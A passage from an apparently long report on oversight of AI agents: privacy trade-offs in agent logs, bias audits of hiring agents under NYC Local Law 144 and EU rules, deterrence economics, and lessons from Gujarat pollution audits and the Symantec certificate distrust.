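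### What privacy protections cost the reviewer

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists several ways to balance complete logging with privacy, including encrypting selected fields and restricting access by purpose. It adds that logs shared between organisations need more detailed rules. The table compares five protections for the email agent's log.

| Protection | What an intruder could learn | What the reviewer loses |
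|---|---|---|
| Fewer fields | Only what the operator chose to record | Any rule that depends on a missing field |
| Keyed hashes in place of names and numbers | How often the agent dealt with the same person | The person's identity, unless the key holder helps |
| Encryption with deletable keys | Nothing readable without the keys | The contents, once the operator destroys the key |
| Staged access | Only what the stolen account can open | Time, and clues in text the reviewer had no reason to request |
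| A log of who reads the log | As much as before, but with a trace | The secrecy of what the reviewer is looking for |

The safest way for an operator to handle private data is not to record it. For the rule about health data, the company can log the category of information and leave out the diagnosis without making the review harder. It must still record the recipient, because the reviewer has to know whether the email went outside the company.

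Replacing a recipient's phone number with an ordinary hash looks like a good compromise, but it protects almost nothing. British mobile numbers consist of 07 and nine more digits, so there are at most one billion of them. Someone who steals the log can recover the numbers like this:

1. Hash the first possible number, 07000 000000.
2. Compare the result with every code in the log.
3. Repeat with the next number until none are left.

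A computer that calculates ten million hashes a second, which is a modest rate, can hash every possible British mobile number in 100 seconds. Someone who steals a log of hashed numbers can match these results against it and recover every British mobile number it contains. This works without breaking the hash function because there are so few possible numbers. Adding a different random value to each number before hashing it doesn't help much if the log also contains those values, because the thief still needs at most 100 seconds for each entry.

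The same weakness affects the hash of an action's details in Sharif's proposed log format. A long email is hard to guess, but if the action only looks up one of 50,000 customers, a thief with the customer list can try them all in a fraction of a second.

A keyed hash combines the number with a long secret key before calculating the code, so the thief can't test guesses without the key. The same number always produces the same code, so a reviewer can still notice that the agent emailed or texted one person 40 times in a day. The harness and the mail gateway need to use the same key, or the reviewer can't match their records. To find out whether a code belongs to a particular customer, the reviewer needs help from whoever holds the key. If only the operator holds it, a reviewer who doubts the operator would have to trust its answers. The codes are still personal data under the GDPR for the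 operator, which can reverse them.

Encryption with deletable keys suits message text better, since a reviewer has to read the text to judge its meaning. It also avoids the conflict between deletion and tamper evidence. If the log's hashes cover the encrypted text, the operator can make the text unreadable by destroying the key, and the hash chain stays intact.

In the system by Bindschaedler and colleagues, software calculates the key for each log entry from a master key that covers a whole period. Deleting one entry's key doesn't make the entry unreadable while the master key exists, because anyone who has the master key can calculate the entry's key again. But if the operator destroys a master key that covers all of March, every customer's data from that month is erased. Separate keys for each customer would solve this, though the operator would have many more keys to manage. Bindschaedler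 and colleagues write that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR's rules on erasure depends partly on the jurisdiction and on whether the remaining details can still be linked to a person.

With staged access, the reviewer starts with categories, times and coded recipients, and opens the text only for entries that need it. A reviewer checking the log from the travel insurer would open entry 6 and perhaps entry 5, to see whether the redaction worked, and would never see the medical claim. The reviewer's contractual right of access should cover this text, so the operator can't quietly refuse a request. The reviewer should also open some entries at random, because an email the agent has miscategorized looks harmless until someone reads it.

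Finally, the people who read the log also need to be monitored, just as the hospital monitored its staff. A record of who opened which entries can expose an employee who uses the agent's log to track a neighbour. But it also lets the operator see which entries the reviewer opened, which may reveal how the reviewer chose them. Someone other than the operator could hold the record of the reviewer's searches until the review is over. That record can be limited to the reader's name, the time, the entry opened and the reason, and it should not copy the entry's text.

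## How do logs and reviews help to find and correct bias?

Bias rarely shows in a single log entry. If an agent rejects a woman's job application because she has too little experience, a reviewer would have to compare hundreds of decisions to discover that the agent tends to overlook the same lack of experience in men.

Sometimes bias comes from an explicit rule, which a reviewer could find in the software's settings. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law on hiring tools, mentions a US age discrimination case, settled in 2023, over software that automatically rejected all older applicants. More often, no rule mentions age, sex or race, and the bias shows only in the results.

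### The impact ratio and the four-fifths guideline

Bias audits of hiring tools usually compare selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the agent advances to the next stage. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If the agent advances 300 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 84 of 400 in group B, their selection rates are 30% and 21%, and group B's impact ratio is 0.70.

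1. Group A's selection rate is 300 ÷ 1,000, or 30 per cent.
2. Group B's selection rate is 84 ÷ 400, or 21 per cent.
3. Group B's impact ratio is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.70.

Under a long-standing US federal guideline, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The agent's ratio of 0.70 is below this threshold of 0.80. However, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). An April 2025 executive order also directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended discrimination, so employers face less federal pressure than the guideline suggests.

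A ratio of 0.70 is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the agent discriminated unlawfully. Fewer applicants in group B might hold a licence that the job requires. An agent with a ratio of 0.95 could still be unfair. It might reject group B's strongest applicants and advance weaker ones, or it might treat disabled people badly, which an audit that compares only race and sex would not detect.

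Some agents score applicants instead of selecting them. For these agents, New York's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. If half of each group scores above the median, the ratio of the groups' shares is 1.00, even if the company interviews only the top 5 per cent and all of them belong to group A.

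### Applicants missing from the log

Now suppose an online form rejected 100 of group B's applicants, perhaps for a gap in their employment, before they reached the agent. If the log starts with the agent, it omits these applicants.

| Applicants counted | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who applied | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 84 of 400 (21%) | 0.70 |
| Everyone in the agent's log | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 84 of 300 (28%) | 0.93 |

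The system now appears to pass comfortably because the log is incomplete, even though every entry in it is accurate. The ratio of 0.93 is correct for the agent's own step. But the form let through 75 per cent of group B and, in this example, everyone in group A, so its ratio was 0.75. Multiplying the two ratios gives 0.70 again.

A reviewer should therefore calculate the ratio for each step and for the whole process. Two steps with ratios of 0.85 would each pass the four-fifths guideline, but together they would produce a ratio of 0.72.

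### Small groups

Chance also affects the ratio. For the full example, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 0.87. The gap between the groups is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the agent's long-run ratio could be on either side of 0.80. With a quarter as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 0.46 to 1.07, which includes 1, the ratio when both groups are selected at the same rate.

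For very small groups, one decision can change the result. In a worked example in the rules for the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), a tool selected seven of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. Their ratio is 0.79. If the tool had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.90.

The city's rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The auditor must justify this and still publish the group's size and selection rate. Leaving out unreliable figures is understandable, but the same groups may then go unexamined every year. The audits examined in *Null Compliance* omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups. It would be better to publish each ratio with its interval, or to combine several years of data if the tool hasn't changed.

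### What the log needs for a bias test

| What to log | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Every candidate considered, including those who failed an early question or withdrew | The selection rate comes out too high |
| The job, and the stage each candidate reached | The reviewer cannot tell which step caused the difference |
| The version of the agent, its model and its prompt | Good and bad versions average out |
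| The agent's recommendation and any human override | A recruiter's corrections hide the agent's bias, or the reverse |
| The final outcome, such as an offer | The reviewer cannot check whether the agent's criteria predict anything useful |

Logging versions matters because one ratio can combine results from two versions of an agent that behave very differently. Suppose the company changed the prompt halfway through the hiring round. Before the change, the agent advanced 150 of 500 applicants in group A and 60 of 200 in group B, a ratio of 1.00. Afterwards it advanced 150 of 500 and 24 of 200, a ratio of 0.40. The totals are still 300 of 1,000 and 84 of 400, so without prompt versions in the log, the reviewer would see only the combined ratio of 0.70. They would have no reason to suspect the new prompt, even though restoring the old one might solve the problem.

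Overrides can hide a fault in the same way. If recruiters noticed the pattern and advanced 20 of the group B applicants the agent had rejected, the ratio for the final decisions would rise to 0.87. The agent would be as biased as before, and the final decisions would show that bias again once the recruiters stopped checking.

The company can learn how well the people it hired performed, but better logging can't show how the people it rejected would have done.

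### Finding out who belongs to which group

Even with this log, a reviewer can't calculate the ratio for a bias test without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. But privacy rules on data minimisation push operators to leave out race, health and religion. There are three main ways to deal with this conflict.

The simplest way to learn applicants' race and sex is to ask them. Their answers are usually the best evidence of how they identify, and the company can store them separately from the application so that the agent never sees them. But many people prefer not to answer. Of the 116 New York audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83 per cent reported missing information on race or sex for some applicants.

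Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants gave no answer, the extreme cases are that all of them belong to one group and that the tool either rejected or selected them all:

- lowest possible selection rate = selected ÷ (applicants + *x*)
- highest possible selection rate = (selected + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*)

In the city's worked example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84, but the race or sex of another 250 people was unknown. By this method, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Among audits that disclosed how many people had unknown race or sex, 70 per cent of ratios could have been below 0.80 in the worst case. If those people resembled the others in race and sex, the figure would fall to 28 per cent. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely, but even the milder assumption leaves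 many passing results in doubt.

A company can instead estimate each applicant's group from details such as surname and address. This fills the gaps, but random mistakes usually make the groups look more alike than they are. Suppose the method puts 100 people from group A into group B and 100 from group B into group A, regardless of what the agent decided about them. Group A now appears to have 291 successes out of 1,000 and group B 93 out of 400. The ratio of group B's success rate to group A's rises from 0.70 to 0.80, which makes the disparity look smaller than it is. The method also assigns a guessed race to people who may have chosen not to disclose theirs.

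Paired test cases require no sensitive data about real people. A reviewer submits two applications that are identical except for one detail that suggests the applicant's group, such as a first name. Suppose that the agent advances only the group A version in 30 of 200 pairs and only the group B version in 10. If the detail made no difference, these 40 pairs should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about twice in 1,000 tests.

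Because only one detail differs within a pair, a difference in the decisions is good evidence that the detail caused it. An impact ratio cannot provide that evidence. But the test examines only the detail that the reviewer changed. It would miss the online form's rule about employment gaps, because both versions have the same employment history. Paired tests are inexpensive, so a company could run them after every change to the agent and use self-reported data once or twice a year to look for problems they miss. The log should label the test applications where the agent can't read the label, so that they can be kept out of the real figures.

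### The EU's rule on sensitive data

An exception in EU law allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) widened this exception in July 2026 by replacing Article 10(5) of the AI Act with Article 4a. Article 10(5) covered only providers of high-risk systems, while Article 4a also covers organisations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. For the newly included groups, the exception applies only if the bias is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination, and the article does not oblige them to look for such bias.

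The company must also meet these conditions:

- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
- the company limits reuse of the data and protects it, for example by replacing names with codes
- only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access
- no other party receives or can access the data
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
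- its records explain why it needed the data

The first condition favours paired tests, because a company would have to explain why invented applicants were not enough. Guessing people's ethnicity instead of asking them would probably not avoid the rule, since a guess is still information about a person's ethnicity.

The ban on access by other parties creates a problem for independent review because the article does not explain whether an outside auditor counts as another party. A cautious company could run the auditor's program on its own computers and hand over only the totals for each group. The auditor would then need another way to check that the program had received every applicant's data, such as comparing the totals with the number of applications in the recruitment website's records.

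### New York City's Local Law 144

A New York City law, in force since July 2023, requires bias audits of automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results, including the selection rates and impact ratios. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

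The rules define an independent auditor as someone who can exercise objective and impartial judgement. They disqualify anyone who:

- has been involved in using, developing or distributing the tool
- is employed by the employer or the tool's supplier at any point during the audit
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit

This excludes the supplier's own staff, but the employer can choose and pay the auditor. The bans on employment and financial interests apply only during the audit, so an auditor could take a job with the supplier the following month.

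The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.30 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Illinois addresses discrimination more directly. Its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

#### What researchers found

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell University graduates, so compliance may differ in other kinds of work.

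The low numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two employers could use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and 23 of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey said they were not. The study calls this "null compliance": an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

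Employers may also have withheld bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.80, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. This can be rational, because an employer that doesn't publish its audit risks at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while publishing a low ratio could help applicants win a much larger lawsuit.

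Gerchick and colleagues found more low ratios in their larger collection of 116 audits, which runs to November 2024. Just over half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.80. This is consistent with the earlier result because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, and one low ratio is enough for the audit to be counted.

#### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline with test complaints, and 75 per cent of the calls never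 reached the department.

The department had also examined 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how companies published the results. The department had made little use of its own investigation procedures or the city's technology experts. It had taken few enforcement actions and had not checked whether companies fixed the problems.

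The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and too few resources to do much beyond answering complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, report that the department declined to study why it received so few complaints, to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigate the violations the Comptroller had found.

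The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). It also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. WilmerHale advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. If Levine applies this more active approach to Local Law 144, the department would look for violations without waiting for a complaint, which it previously refused to do.

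### Which link failed

All three of the law's main safeguards were weak. Many audits revealed little about the tools employers used. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that tested tools on invented applicants whose scores came from a random number generator. Other audits combined data from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that published the audit. More than half of the audits included a ratio above 1, which is impossible under the city's definition.

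The second problem was that employers could keep bad results to themselves, which better audits would not have solved. The law relied on employers to decide that it covered them and then to publish evidence that might be used against them in court. The city keeps no central collection of audits, so nobody could easily notice when a report was missing or had disappeared.

The department's failure to follow up did the most damage, because only the department could have corrected the other two weaknesses. It could have asked employers without a published audit how they used their tools, and it could have rejected audits with impossible ratios. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could act without a complaint and rarely did. The 32 companies the department examined came from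 researchers' lists of published audits, so the review could not find employers that had published nothing.

### From a finding to a verified correction

A reviewer who finds a ratio of 0.70 should first check that the log includes everyone who applied, then identify which step and which version caused the difference. In the meantime, the company should stop the agent and the online form from rejecting anyone without a person's approval. If the cause is the form's question about employment gaps, the company should remove it unless the job really requires unbroken employment. It should also reconsider the 100 people the form rejected, if the job is still open. At group A's selection rate, 120 applicants from group B would have advanced instead of 84.

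To verify a change, the reviewer should first run the company's existing applications through the old and new versions and compare the decisions. This avoids waiting for another hiring round and keeps differences between one year's applicants and the next out of the comparison. Paired tests can then check for new problems. The company should not choose the test data or the measure after seeing the results. Gerchick and colleagues warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that produces the most flattering figures.

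The reviewer should look at the selection rates as well as the ratio. If the new version advances 210 of 1,000 applicants in group A and still advances 84 of 400 in group B, the ratio rises to 1.00, but nobody in group B is better off. Setting a lower pass mark for group B would also be a poor solution, since US law bars employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes.

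The final check uses real decisions, which take time to accumulate. Suppose the corrected system advances 300 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 114 of 400 in group B in the next round. The ratio is 0.95, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.14. That is a clear improvement on 0.70, but even with 1,400 new applicants, the reviewer cannot quite rule out a long-run ratio below 0.80. The reviewer should keep the finding open until a later round narrows the interval.

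In the EU, the company also has to decide when to delete the sensitive data. A sensible reading of Article 4a is that the bias is corrected only when a test confirms it, since the company could not verify the correction if it deleted the data as soon as an engineer changed the form. The company must still delete the data when the retention period ends. It can keep the totals for each group and version as the baseline for the next review, as long as no group is so small that the totals identify someone.

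## When do audits change the conduct of those audited?

A company whose recruitment agent has an impact ratio of 0.70 may correct the fault, or it may decide that the correction would cost more than the finding. Economists describe that kind of decision with a simple condition. An operator that weighs only costs will conform if

chance of a sanction × size of the sanction ≥ gain from not conforming

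If an operator saves €10,000 by skipping approvals for external emails and has a 10 per cent chance of being sanctioned, the sanction must cost it at least €100,000 to cancel the expected gain. That cost includes fines, lost customers and any other losses.

A 10 per cent chance of a €20,000 fine would satisfy Feigenbaum and colleagues' definition of accountability, because the fine exceeds what the company gains by skipping approvals. But the fine would average only €2,000, which is less than the gain, so a company that weighs only costs would keep skipping them.

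### Five steps from a breach to a sanction

An operator faces a sanction only if all five of these steps happen. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened, and the values are illustrative.

| Step | Chance | How it can fail | Sanction needed if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log records the breach | 0.9 | The harness leaves out the email | 13 times the gain |
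| The reviewer selects it | 0.5 | The sample does not include the email | 7 times |
| The reviewer recognises it | 0.5 | The reviewer mistakes a click for an approval | 7 times |
| The reviewer reports it | 0.6 | The reviewer fears losing a client | 9 times |
| Someone acts on the report | 0.5 | The regulator has no staff to spare | 7 times |

The overall chance is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 6.75 per cent. The sanction must therefore be about 15 times the gain, or €148,000 for the company that saves €10,000.

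With these values, a perfect log would only reduce the necessary sanction from 15 to 13 times the gain, while a regulator or customer that acted on every report would halve the necessary sanction. If one of the steps never happens, no sanction is large enough. New York's Local Law 144 came close to that situation, because the city rarely looked for employers that had published no audit.

Enforcement can also fail years after a finding. By October 2026, Public Citizen, a US consumer group, had counted 205 corporate enforcement cases that the Trump administration had dropped or reversed, including criminal investigations, lawsuits and settlements that companies had already reached with the previous administration (Jaeger, 2026). A company that expects the next government to drop its case has less reason to fear enforcement by the current one.

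Wrongful sanctions weaken deterrence too. If a conforming operator still has a 2 per cent chance of a sanction, perhaps because reviewers misread logs, conforming reduces its risk by only 4.75 percentage points. The sanction then has to be 21 times the gain from violating the standard.

Repeated breaches give reviewers more chances to catch an agent. If each of ten breaches has a separate 6.75 per cent chance of leading to a sanction, the chance of at least one sanction is about 50 per cent. But an agent's breaches often escape notice for the same reason. If the breaches are ten emails and the log omits recipients, reviewers can't tell from the log who received any of them.

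Some operators also cannot pay their fines in full. A start-up with €50,000 in the bank loses the same amount whether it is fined €50,000 or €148,000. The insurance scheme by Hua and colleagues avoids this problem by requiring the agent's provider to set money aside in advance.

### Mistakes and ignorance

Many operators break rules without weighing the consequences. For example, a company that uses SWE-agent may not know that its logs omit refused tool calls. A larger fine might give the company a reason to check its logs, but a reviewer who showed it the missing calls would help more.

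Audits can therefore teach as well as deter, and it is often hard to tell which has happened. In the hospital trial, an email warning almost eliminated repeat breaches, although the hospital was not disciplining anyone at the time. The employees may have learned that the rule applied to them, or they may have been deterred by learning that someone was watching.

If an operator didn't know about a fault, the reviewer should explain it and set a deadline for fixing it. If the same fault returns after the deadline, the operator is much less likely to be unaware of it, and a sanction makes more sense.

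### The available consequences

The mildest consequence is corrective action, in which the operator fixes the fault and a reviewer retests it. In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC recommends recording each finding's severity, the institution's fix, the retest result, and the expiry date of any exception. If exceptions don't expire, an operator can leave a finding open indefinitely without penalty.

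An operator can also restrict the agent while fixing the fault, for example by removing its permission to email outsiders. AIUC lists possible decisions ranging from conditional approval to suspension and retirement. Under its proposal, the financial institution that uses the agent decides, not the assessor or the supplier. The institution understands the business, but it also benefits from keeping the agent running.

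A certification body can suspend or withdraw a certificate, but this hurts the supplier only as much as its customers care about the certificate. A customer who wants the sanction to work should therefore require the certificate in the contract and reserve the right to leave if it lapses. Customers also need to know when a certificate has been suspended or withdrawn, and a public register would be more reliable than waiting for the supplier to tell them.

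An insurer can respond more gradually, by raising the premium, refusing to cover certain actions or making the operator pay more of each claim. Suppose an insurer reads the approvals log every year and raises a €40,000 premium by a quarter when approvals are missing. The operator then loses all of the €10,000 it saved by skipping them. A modest penalty can deter as well as a very large one if it is imposed much more reliably. This works only if the insurer checks the log, and an insurer competing for customers may prefer a short questionnaire.

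False claims about certification are easier to prove than most breaches, because a customer can check the advertisement against the certification body's records without opening the agent's log. If the supplier does not hold the certificate it advertises, or the certificate covers a different product, the customer may have a claim for misleading advertising or breach of contract.

Legal penalties can be much larger. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start to apply, breaches can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For misleading an authority or a notified body, the maximum is €7.5 million or 1 per cent. For small companies, the lower of the two amounts applies in each case. If the chance of being caught is 6.75 per cent, a fine of €15 million would deter only breaches that gain a company up to about €1 million, even if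 every company caught had to pay it in full. Authorities rarely start with the maximum.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that better audits can change conduct comes from pollution regulation rather than from work on software agents. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

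The plants chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. This happened even though the existing rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

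Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system with four changes:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, which was high enough to cover the measurements
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the auditors' readings
- in the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeated ones earned more

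The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, engineers repeated readings in both groups. The estimates from this exercise imply the following:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the legal limit, according to the auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Readings over the legal limit, according to the engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |

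Auditors reported about a third as many readings over the limit as the engineers found under the old system, and 86 per cent as many under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come only from bringing in more honest firms.

Readings in the old reports also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. For airborne dust, auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the engineers placed 19 per cent there. An auditor who invents a figure in that range makes the plant look legal without making it seem remarkably clean.

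About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Several extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflated the result. When Duflo and colleagues limited the influence of the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

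The regulator's records help explain why the dirtiest plants responded. When inspectors found pollution less than one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10 per cent of the resulting actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off a plant's utilities. When they found pollution above ten times the limit, more than 70 per cent were. A more truthful report therefore put a very dirty plant at serious risk, while a plant slightly over the limit could expect little more than a letter or a citation. The dirtiest plants' response is what the deterrence condition predicts. Those plants may also have learned the most from an accurate reading, but auditors were supposed to give advice under both systems, so learning is a weaker explanation.

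The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and without repeated readings an auditor could keep the higher fee and do no extra work. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. But this comparison over time was not randomized, and something else may have changed that year.

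The new system was probably worth the money. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that it cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

#### Could the same changes work for agents?

A certification scheme for agents could copy all four changes. AIUC already authorises the firms that audit against its standard, so it could also assign an auditor to each applicant and pay the auditor from applicants' fees. Checking an audit by repeating it would be easier than in Gujarat, because a plant's emissions may change between visits, but two reviewers can read the same log. If the second reviewer finds three unapproved emails and the first reported none, a change in conditions cannot explain the difference.

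The engineers in Gujarat measured the pollution themselves. The second reviewer of an agent should likewise start from an outside source, such as the mail gateway's records, rather than the agent's own log.

The lack of sanctions is a bigger obstacle. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had disconnected the utilities of about one in ten of these plants. Most companies that use an AI customer service agent don't face an authority that has comparable powers and reads their audit reports. For them, the Gujarat changes might well make reports more accurate without improving conduct much, unless customers or insurers act on the reports.

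### Public logs of website certificates

Browser makers imposed that missing sanction on Symantec, a security company that was also a certificate authority. Certificate authorities issue digital certificates that let a browser check that it has reached, for example, the real google.com. These are unrelated to certificates of conformance such as AIUC-1. Before issuing a website certificate, an authority must confirm that the applicant controls the site's address, because someone with a false certificate may be able to impersonate the site.

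Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs built on Merkle trees, and anyone can search the logs for certificates that should not exist.

#### How outsiders found the certificates

Opera's *Misissued certificates* recounts that in 2015 Google found a public log entry for a google.com certificate it had never ordered. SecurityWeek reported that Thawte, a Symantec brand, had issued the certificate. The entry was in the log because in January of that year Google's browser, Chrome, had begun to require logging for certificates with the strictest identity checks.

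After an investigation, Symantec disclosed that it had issued 23 test certificates without the website owners' knowledge. Google then found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work", according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). After another audit, Symantec disclosed another 164 certificates for 76 website addresses, and 2,458 for addresses that nobody had registered. In response, Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward.

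Symantec's official auditors also reported problems for the year to November 2015: the test certificates, employees with unauthorised access to the issuing system, and a failure to review system logs. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* acknowledges that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, did not object when it received these reports, and concludes that it would be unreasonable to act later on their existence alone.

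In January 2017, an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, searched the public logs for certificates containing words such as "test" and "example" and found about 270 suspicious ones from several authorities. In his report, recorded in Mozilla's *Symantec*, he doubted that there was an organization named "test" located in "test, Korea".

CrossCert, a South Korean company that checked applications on Symantec's behalf, had issued 127 of the certificates. *Symantec Response T* (Medin, 2017) gives Symantec's account of how this happened. CrossCert's staff had completed training and passed exams on the rules. Symantec's software flagged the certificates correctly, but CrossCert's managers authorised the staff to override the warnings. Staff ignorance was therefore not the main problem. False alarms may have contributed, since people cleared most of the software's warnings after checking them.

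CrossCert had even received a clean audit from the South Korean arm of Ernst & Young. The audit covered July 2015 to June 2016, and CrossCert had issued all 127 certificates outside that period. Medin also reports that the auditors had left some of CrossCert's issuing systems out of their sample to save money, without disclosing this in their report. Symantec's own auditor, KPMG, might not have noticed. Symantec told Mozilla that for 2014 and 2015, KPMG had focused on whether Symantec had received its partners' audit reports and on the opinions in them.

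#### How browsers imposed the sanction

In March 2017, Google announced a plan to gradually withdraw Chrome's trust in Symantec's certificates. It had concluded that Symantec had wrongly issued at least 30,000 of them, according to CircleID (2017). Symantec strongly objected.

After a public debate, the browser makers agreed on a timetable. According to Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), in April 2018 Chrome would reject certificates that Symantec had issued before June 2016, when Google began requiring full logging. In October 2018, it would reject nearly all the rest. Firefox planned to follow the same steps within weeks. Visitors to a website that still used one of these certificates would see an error, so its owner had to replace the certificate. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* confirms that Chrome carried out its plan in stages.

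Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor, instead of building new systems that the browsers would trust. The sanction therefore ended Symantec's role as a certificate authority, but it took three years from Google's first discovery to the final step. A faster withdrawal would have broken many websites whose owners had done nothing wrong.

Browsers still use this sanction. In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, another long-established authority, after years of compliance failures. Entrust's existing certificates continued to work until they expired, which spared its customers much of the disruption.

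The extent to which the threat deters other authorities is unclear. Google's measures in 2015 did not prevent the later failure at CrossCert, which started a testing feature for customers in mid-2016. CrossCert may have expected the sanction to fall on Symantec, or may not have considered the sanction at all.

#### What agents lack

Website certificates are short and public by design, and the owner of google.com can immediately spot a false one. Nobody could publish an email agent's log in the same way, because it contains customers' addresses and complaints. If the entries were coded to hide those details, an outsider could not tell whether a person had approved an email.

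A public register of agent certificates would be more practical. It could list each certified agent, its version, the scope and date of the audit, the audit firm, and any suspension. Customers and researchers could notice an agent that had added a payment tool since its last audit, or an audit firm that never reported a serious finding. They would still need someone with access to the logs to check what the agent had done.

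The browser makers' other advantage was that a few of them could make Symantec's certificates worthless through a software update, and they did not depend on Symantec for income. The closest equivalents for agents are probably companies that control access, such as mail services, payment networks and online marketplaces. A payment network could refuse requests from agents without a valid certificate, which would make the last of the five steps almost automatic. But many of these companies also sell agents, so they might be slower to exclude their own products than a competitor's.

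### The allegations against Delve

A 2026 dispute over SOC 2 reports raises the possibility that an audit can involve very little checking. Delve, a start-up, sells software that helps companies collect evidence for SOC 2 and other certifications. Inc. reported that it had been backed by Y Combinator, a well-known start-up investor, and valued at $300 million.

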